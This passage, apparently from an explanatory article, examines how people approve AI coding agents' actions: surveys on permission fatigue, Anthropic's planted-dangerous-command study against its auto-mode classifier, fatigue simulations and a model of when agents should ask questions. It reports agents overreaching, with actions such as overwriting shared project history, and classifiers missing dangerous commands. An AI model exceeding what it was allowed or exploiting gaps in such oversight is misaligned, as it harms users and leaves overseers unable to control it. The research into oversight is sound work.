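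Surveys provide better evidence that people become less careful, although they rely on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About a third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This suggests many people save their attention for riskier requests, which is sensible if they can recognise them.

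Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that developers who reviewed code carefully were not necessarily careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67 percent for other developers, but the difference was not reliable. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not.

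### The planted command

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

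Testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 percent).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If these testers had checked every command the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more. They refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so a person clicking through prompts is a weak backup for the classifier.

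Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people getting worse as sessions get longer, but the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

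One reason may be that they had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more closely, and would know better which commands are normal for the project. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The 13.6 percent figure may therefore not reflect how developers behave in their own work.

The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner, which would put more careless people in the late group. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to plant the command. Planting several commands in each session would let it compare each tester's early and late responses, but the first command might put testers on guard.

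### Fatigue or learned trust

Even if the decline is real, fatigue may not be the cause. A tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts out expecting one command in 50 to be dangerous. A careful check takes 40 seconds, and catching a dangerous command saves an hour of repairs. The first check therefore saves 72 seconds on average (3,600 / 50), more than it takes. After 50 harmless commands, the developer might reasonably expect only one in 100 to be dangerous. A check then saves an average of 36 seconds, less than it takes, so the developer stops checking without being tired. If a dangerous command could destroy a month of work, checking would still be worthwhile.

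A break could help to tell the two explanations apart, because it should restore a tired reviewer's attention but not change a trusting reviewer's expectations. It was also hard to separate fatigue from judgement in studies of nurses' slow responses to alarms.

An independent experiment suggests that people can do much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance.

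The published differences imply that people who judged every action let through about 40 percent of the seven overreaching ones. The automated reviewer, which was not Anthropic's, let through about 46 percent, and the group with rules about 60 percent. Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, and participants had only 18 to judge. More than a third of the actions were overreaching, so participants had little reason to assume that the next one would be fine.

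The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them approved the largest share of overreaching actions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. If fatigue were the only factor, people who saw fewer prompts should have approved a smaller share, but the groups differed in more than the number of prompts.

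Usage data also suggests that users learn to trust the agent. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40 percent by their 750th session. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. At least some of them seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step.

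*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. One remedy it proposes is to plant known errors in an agent's work and give reviewers a break or more training when they miss them. Regular planted errors would also counter learned trust, because reviewers could no longer assume that every prompt was harmless. The paper also suggests reviewing related actions as a batch, so that reviewers judge finished work instead of one command at a time.

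### What to keep reviewing by hand

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer and writer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant prompts. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the planted commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would prefer to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would make a classifier's mistakes matter less.

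Anthropic tested the first version of auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been checking every action carefully. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

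This advice doesn't necessarily conflict with a study in which people missed 86 percent of dangerous commands, because those people were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. Someone who sees two prompts a day, both about production systems, has more time for each and more reason to expect a problem. Claude Code has rules that force a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, so a developer could require one before every release and leave the rest to the classifier. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

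### When asking more catches less

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated what happens when a reviewer who gets tired is asked about more actions. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer, so lowering the threshold sent the reviewer more actions.

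A dangerous action could get through because the software never asked about it or because the tired reviewer approved it. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches only one in five from the 65th onwards.

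| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer more approval requests helps at first because the reviewer catches actions that the software would have allowed. Once there are more requests than the reviewer can handle, each extra one lowers the chance of catching later dangers. Suppose 20 dangerous actions are still to come, and one more request lowers the chance of catching each by 2 percentage points. The reviewer then catches 0.4 fewer of them on average, so the request is worthwhile only if there is more than a 40 percent chance that the reviewer will catch a dangerous action by checking it.

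Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption, not fitted to data from real people, and that the harm from asking too much follows directly from it. If a reviewer caught the same share of dangerous actions all day, however small that share, asking about everything would let the fewest through, and the only reason to ask less would be to save time and avoid disruption. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes another simulation with assumed fatigue, in which the ranking of policies for when to ask changed with the fatigue settings.

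The curve also fits Anthropic's testers badly. Turan's simulated reviewer starts with a perfect catch rate and never falls below 20 percent, while the testers caught about 17 percent even early in a session. The simulated reviewer also doesn't recover after a rest. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary coding, so the best shares in the table don't show how often a real agent should ask.

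### When to ask and when to look for the answer

Agents also interrupt people because they lack information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, but Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. An agent can sometimes find the answer itself, which leaves the person free to help other agents.

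In October 2026, Wang and colleagues modeled agents that share one person, who is free only some of the time and answers one question at a time. In their example, two coding agents work for the same developer. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The answers may be in the project's tests or old bug reports.

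Consider an agent that has asked its question and has no other work. While the developer is busy, it should keep searching as long as

*q* × (*h* + *w* / *a*) > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, *h* the cost of the developer's time to answer, *w* the cost of each period of delay, *a* the chance that the developer is free in any period, and *c* the cost of a search. The average wait for the developer is 1/*a* periods, so the bracket is what a successful search saves.

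In one of the paper's examples, *h* and *w* are 1, *a* is one half and *c* is 0.1. A successful search then saves 3 units, so searching is worthwhile while its chance of success is above about 3.3 percent. The records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and if they do, each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it. The chance of success starts at 30 percent and falls to 4.3 percent after four failures and 2.2 percent after five, so the agent should stop after the fifth failure.

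When the agent should ask in the first place depends on how much the question disrupts the developer.

| Cost of the interruption | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | None |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If an interruption would barely disrupt the developer's work, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If an interruption would be very disruptive, the agent should try a sixth search before asking, because success would spare the developer the interruption. If a question were already waiting, the agent would have stopped after five searches.

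In another example, asking early helps when an agent has other work to do. The records contain the answer half the time, and one search shows whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the developer has to answer in 50 percent of cases. If the developer is free to answer, an agent with one more step of its own to finish should ask immediately and work on that step. The developer then answers in 75 percent of cases, but the total cost is lower than if the agent had searched first. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would discourage this better policy.

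The best order for answering questions can also change when another agent joins the queue. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and a 75 percent chance of finding its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and a 10 percent chance. With these two agents, the developer should answer A first. If agent C arrives with a question that only the developer can answer, the developer should instead answer B first while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the developer free for C.

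Wang and colleagues also tested their method with real AI agents doing purchasing tasks, four at a time. When the person was free a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the method cost 11 percent less on average than a policy in which each agent ignored the others, though the savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always free and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

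The model assumes that every answer is right and that an agent never proceeds on a guess. Real coding agents often guess and redo the work if the guess was wrong, which can be more efficient than asking. The model also assigns the same penalty to the tenth interruption as to the first, so it leaves out the fatigue that drives Turan's results.

An agent can look up a time zone more easily than it can look up whether it has permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. An agent that searched old messages for permission could make the same mistake, so it should ask before any risky action that the developer has not clearly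 approved.
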